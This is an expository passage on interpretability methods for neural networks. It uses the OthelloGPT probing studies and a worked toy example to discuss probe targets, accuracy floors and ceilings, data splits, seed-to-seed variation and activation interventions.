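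Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the probe linear but labelled each disc relative to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's. Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with about 75% when discs were labelled black or white.

The rules may explain why this description fits better. A move is legal if it traps the other player's discs, whatever their colour, so a network that predicts legal moves doesn't need to know which discs are black.

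### Colour, turn and their product

A toy case with one unit shows how each method would handle the two descriptions. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = st is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Suppose the unit's activation is

a = m + e

where e has variance 1 and is unrelated to colour and turn. In a fixed network, e is not random. It stands for everything else in the input that affects the unit.

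If half the discs are black on each player's turns and t = +1 in half the samples, a has variance 2 and m explains half of it. Colour (s) explains none of the variance, because a black disc raises the activation on black's turns and lowers it by the same amount on white's. Turn (t) explains none either, and a linear model with both s and t still scores 0%.

Suppose 80% of the samples come from black's turns, so t averages 0.6. The covariance of s and a is E[s·st] = E[t] = 0.6, and colour alone explains 0.6²/2 = 18% of the variance. The last column of the table shows how often a decoder would identify the colour correctly from the sign of the activation.

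| Samples from black's turns | Explained by m | Explained by s | Colour decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 18% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 32% | 77% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 84% |

A researcher who sampled mostly black's turns and never thought of "mine" would report a unit that responds to colour, and the result would hold up on new games sampled the same way. Adding m to the model corrects the mistake. When 80% of samples come from black's turns, the joint model explains 50% of the variance, with 32 percentage points unique to m, 18 shared and none unique to colour.

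A researcher can find m without thinking of it in advance by fitting one encoding model to black's turns and another to white's. Colour explains 50% of the variance in each, but its weight is +1 in the first model and −1 in the second. This change of sign shows that colour and turn interact. Adding the product st as a third feature also reveals the interaction.

Adding the product of the two features to each description makes the descriptions equivalent. The set {s, t, st} contains colour, turn and their product. The set {m, t, mt} contains "mine", turn and their product, but m = st and mt = st·t = s, so the two sets contain the same three variables. Every encoding model therefore gives both sets the same score, whatever the penalty and however much data there is. The fitted weights still show that the unit follows st and ignores s, but they can't show whether to call st "mine" or "colour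 combined with turn". The descriptions make different predictions only if the researcher leaves the products out. In that case, {m, t} explains 50% of the variance in balanced data and {s, t} explains none.

The toy case also suggests why the nonlinear probes worked. If another unit carries t, a nonlinear probe can multiply the two activations to recover colour, but a linear probe can't.

### What later Othello studies add

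The linear probe's 75% accuracy for black and white is less impressive than it looks because much of the board can be predicted from simple facts about the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by training decoders on the move number, the position of the square, and who placed a disc there and when, without simulating any flips, and called the resulting accuracy the floor. Always guessing "empty" gives 46%.

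| Target | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so it provides no evidence that the network works out the flips. The probe may have learned almost nothing about colour. If 46% of squares are empty, a probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would score 73%.

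Garg rescales each score to the range between the floor and a ceiling, the accuracy that the full input allows:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for mine and theirs recovers 92% of the headroom, and the nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 45%. Garg treats the nonlinear figure as a lower bound, because the probes were trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. A nonlinear probe has to learn from examples how colour and turn combine, which the labels "mine" and "theirs" already include.

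As with variance partitioning, the result depends on how well the competing features predict the target. When the floor used only the move number and the square, it fell to 62%, and the nonlinear probe's share of the headroom rose to 72%.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board. A linear probe reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 test games. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations, a newly trained linear probe reached 33%, which is chance for three labels. The network therefore has no second linear copy, though this test can't rule out a nonlinear one.

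Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, rewrote the target again. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues instead learned one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, plus a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for a label on a square is

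score = rᵀBf

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and the ordinary probe's directions could be recovered from it almost exactly. Its success is evidence that the 64 squares share a code for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", which the accuracy of 192 unrelated directions can't show. The vectors are not unique, because rotating every f and rotating B to match leaves all the scores unchanged, as with rotated features in an encoding model.

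*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) probes for the rules of the game instead of the state of the board. Its linear probes separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square where the move traps nothing, and onto a square that would be legal only for the opponent. This result is less surprising than the one for the board, because the network learned to output legal moves, so legality has to become easy to read somewhere before the output.

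Cao and colleagues also cite Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version of the network trained on championship games. It predicts a next move after one opening but rejects that move after another opening that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that a probe can read the board almost perfectly from a network that doesn't treat identical boards as the same state. A researcher who wants to know whether the network uses the board consistently has to probe it and also compare its predictions across move orders.

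### Holding out whole games

Nested testing carries over to networks almost unchanged, with games or documents in place of stories. Li and colleagues split their probing data at random by pairs of activation and square, so the validation set contained squares from games that were also in the fitting data. Such a split leaks information because consecutive positions differ by only one new disc and a few flips. The leak probably mattered little here, since Nanda and colleagues, who tested on 1,000 held-out games, list a best accuracy of 98.7% for nonlinear probes on the same labels.

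Garg's procedure is a good one to follow. It puts 60% of the games in a fitting set and 20% in a set for choosing the layer and the decoder, and scores the final probe once on the remaining 20%. Some positions still appear in both the fitting and test sets. Black has only four possible first moves, so the probe has probably been fitted on the opening positions of every test game. Reporting accuracy by move number would show whether this overlap matters. Text has the same problem when documents quote each other or share boilerplate, so researchers should remove duplicates before splitting.

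Choosing a probe target by its test score is as risky as choosing a feature space that way, but a network researcher can use a much larger test set. The best of 48 useless feature spaces would reach a correlation of about 0.11 by chance on 400 test stimuli, but only about 0.002 on a million independent inputs. Confirming the chosen target on a fresh test set takes only computing time.

However, adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't protect against a confound they all share. Garg re-examined published probes for whether a statement is true. On statements comparing two numbers, a decoder that saw only the wording reached 97 to 99%, so a high probe score on those data is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. Probes fitted to number comparisons gave better evidence when they reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where the wording decoder fell to 49%. Network researchers can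 therefore learn more from testing a probe on a new kind of input than from adding many more inputs of the same kind.

### Penalties and partitions

Giving each feature set its own penalty matters in encoding models, where several sets predict the activations together. Large samples make this less necessary, except when some features are rare, like the speaker columns in the speech study by Shen and colleagues.

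Conditional probing combines a baseline with the activations, so regularization has to be balanced between the two. A single penalty could shrink a small baseline too much and make the activations seem to add more than they do. An ordinary decoding probe doesn't have this problem because its only inputs are the activations.

Banded ridge regression also can't settle which variables to call single and which to call products. Suppose single variables get one penalty and products another. With the set {s, t, st}, tuning would switch off the single variables and keep the product. With {m, t, mt}, it would keep the single variables and switch off the product. Both models are right and make nearly the same predictions, but a researcher using the first set would report an interaction, while one using the second would report a plain response to "mine".

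Variance partitioning has the same strengths and faults in a network as in a brain. It exposed the false colour unit because m was among the candidate variables. If the only candidates had been colour and turn, and the data had been balanced, every part of the partition would have been zero, even though colour and turn together determine m completely. Because a partition between linear models can miss variables that matter only in combination, it's worth adding products of the candidates before concluding that a network ignores them.

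### Similarity structure

Similarity structure is most useful for comparing whole layers or networks, but it can also separate some target variables. The toy case has four combinations of colour and turn. If the features are s and t, the squared distance between two combinations is 4 when they differ in one variable and 8 when they differ in both. For m, the distances in the same two cases are 4 and 0. Across the six pairs, the two distance matrices correlate at −1, so they are easy to tell apart.

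Adding the product st to the features s and t makes all the combinations equally far apart. Any two differ in exactly two of the three features, so every squared distance is 8. When all its entries are equal, an RDM can't be correlated with another RDM. A researcher who uses similarity structure to choose a target therefore has to commit to a short list of variables and their relative strengths.

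Strong features also hide weak ones, as in brain data. If a layer represents the move number much more strongly than any square, a poor match between the layer and a description of the board is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the board.

### Substitutes for the noise ceiling

A noise ceiling estimated from repeats has no use in a fixed network, where it is always 1. None of the unexplained variance is measurement noise, but there is also no benchmark for how much a set of features should explain. If the features explain 40% of a layer's variance, they may have missed something important, or the other 60% may be details of no interest, such as the exact identity of every earlier word.

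One substitute is to train a second network with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, then predict the first network's activations from the second's. The accuracy of the prediction estimates how much of what the first network learned any network with this architecture would also learn.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues show how much this estimate depends on where the researcher measures. They trained copies of the image network AlexNet from different random seeds, added Poisson-like noise to the copies' responses to imitate neurons, and compared those responses across 10,000 images. The responses were almost linear transformations of one another just before each layer's nonlinear function. Just after it, ridge regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well,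 especially in the middle layers. The copies matched again at the next layer's inputs.

A linear map can fail to match two copies that hold the same information, because a nonlinear function is applied to each unit's response separately. Suppose one copy has units for x and y and the other has units for x + y and x − y. Before the function is applied, halving the sum and difference of the second copy's responses recovers x and y exactly. Afterwards it doesn't. Thobani and colleagues got much better predictions by undoing the function, fitting a linear map and applying the function again. A seven-layer network fitted to a million images did little better than this method.

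So when a researcher compares target variables, the second run and the feature sets need to predict the same activations through the same kind of map. The number of units in the second run also matters. In the toy case, if the second run's units also follow m, each with unrelated variance of 1, one of them explains only 25% of the first unit's variance, although m explains 50%. Ten of them together explain 45%, because their unrelated parts partly cancel.

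A feature set can score above the second run by describing something that only the first network learned, so the second run isn't a true ceiling either. Scoring far below it is more informative, because it means the features miss something that training reliably produces.

In the decoding direction, Garg's ceiling is how well the complete input determines the target, so the limit comes from missing information rather than noise. Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combined the results of several studies and inferred how much the studies' true effects differed. When the data changed so that sampling error dominated, a probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the representation was about as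 good as before, and R² fell because the data had become less informative.

Researchers can calculate this ceiling only when they know how the data arise, as in a game or a simulation. For published probes of language models, Garg set it to 1 and relied mainly on the floor. The floor can rule out a target before anyone probes the network. One study probed the Llama-2 language models for the coordinates of places in New York City and reported an R² of 0.36 for the largest model. A decoder given only the spelling of the names reached 0.33, with a confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37) that includes the probe's score. For places around the world, the probe reached 0.91 and the spelling decoder 0.61, so the probe had much more to add beyond spelling.

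### Training runs in place of people

Neuroscientists test several people because a result from one volunteer may not hold for others. Likewise, a result from one network may not hold for other networks, however many inputs the study uses. Nanda and colleagues and Garg both probed the weights that Li and colleagues had released. Their agreement strengthens the claim that this network represents "mine" and "theirs", but it is little evidence that another network trained on the same games would do so too.

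Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each trained network as a sample from a population and suggests that the simplest population to study is networks of one design trained from different random seeds. Trott measured how strongly attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, attended to the word immediately before. In nine runs at each of four model sizes, this behaviour appeared at nearly the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but its location in the network varied much more. A claim that networks of this kind develop such heads would therefore generalise, while a claim about a particular head in a particular layer might not.

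van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the data for this kind of inference. They released nine new training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten per size with the run that already existed. The runs differ in their starting weights and in how the text was batched. Probes for seven language properties, including part of speech and sentiment, gave largely consistent results across seeds. Two of the ten largest models were outliers whose training error had spiked, and a researcher with only one of those would have had an unrepresentative network. Similar accuracy also didn't mean identical behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

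For each run, the researcher calculates the difference between two target variables' held-out scores, then tests whether the differences are reliably above zero across runs. If "mine" scores higher than "black" in all ten of ten runs, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.002. If it scores higher in all five of five runs, the test gives p = 0.06. Thousands of test games per run make each difference more precise but don't add to the number of runs.

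The obstacle is the cost of repeating training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) had only one public checkpoint from a stage that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, so it compared the effect of that stage with the difference between two runs of another stage. It warns that this gives no guaranteed bound on the ordinary variation between runs. Nobody outside the developer can repeat the training of the largest models, so outside researchers can honestly make claims only about the one named network they studied.

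*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that when a model's match to brain data varies across random seeds, the variation should resemble the variation between individual animals.

### What a network allows and a brain mostly doesn't

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but complete recordings don't explain a system by themselves. He et al. note that biologists mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

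The supply of inputs is a larger advantage, because it lets the researcher separate variables that ordinary data confound. In the toy case, sampling equally from both players' turns is enough to expose the false colour unit. For the Othello probes, Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" by whether the move number is odd or even, which normally matches whose turn it is. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and the move list doesn't mark the pass. The pass swaps which player makes the odd-numbered moves, so the two definitions give every disc opposite labels until someone passes again. Games with a pass can therefore serve the same purpose as controversial stimuli in vision research. A researcher can generate thousands of them and score both definitions on the positions after the pass.

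The greatest advantage of working with an artificial network is that researchers can change its activations exactly and see what it then does. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at every layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc, the network made an average of 0.10 wrong moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had designed an edit for their nonlinear probe that adjusts the activations step by step until the probe's output matches the new board. That edit did about as well, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves.

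An intervention can test one description against another. Adding a vector for "mine" should make a disc behave as black on black's turns and as white on white's, whereas adding a vector for "black" should make it behave as black on every turn. But a successful intervention doesn't prove that a description is the only correct one. Lee and colleagues reduced the errors to nearly zero both with the ordinary directions and with their factored version. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just flipped. Subtracting it cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses at least one variable that isn't in a list of the discs on the board.

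An intervention also doesn't show how the network reaches its answer. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a network even if it processes that information several layers later. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the network often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. Editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several ways to find a legal move late in the game, perhaps including simpler ones that need only part of the board.
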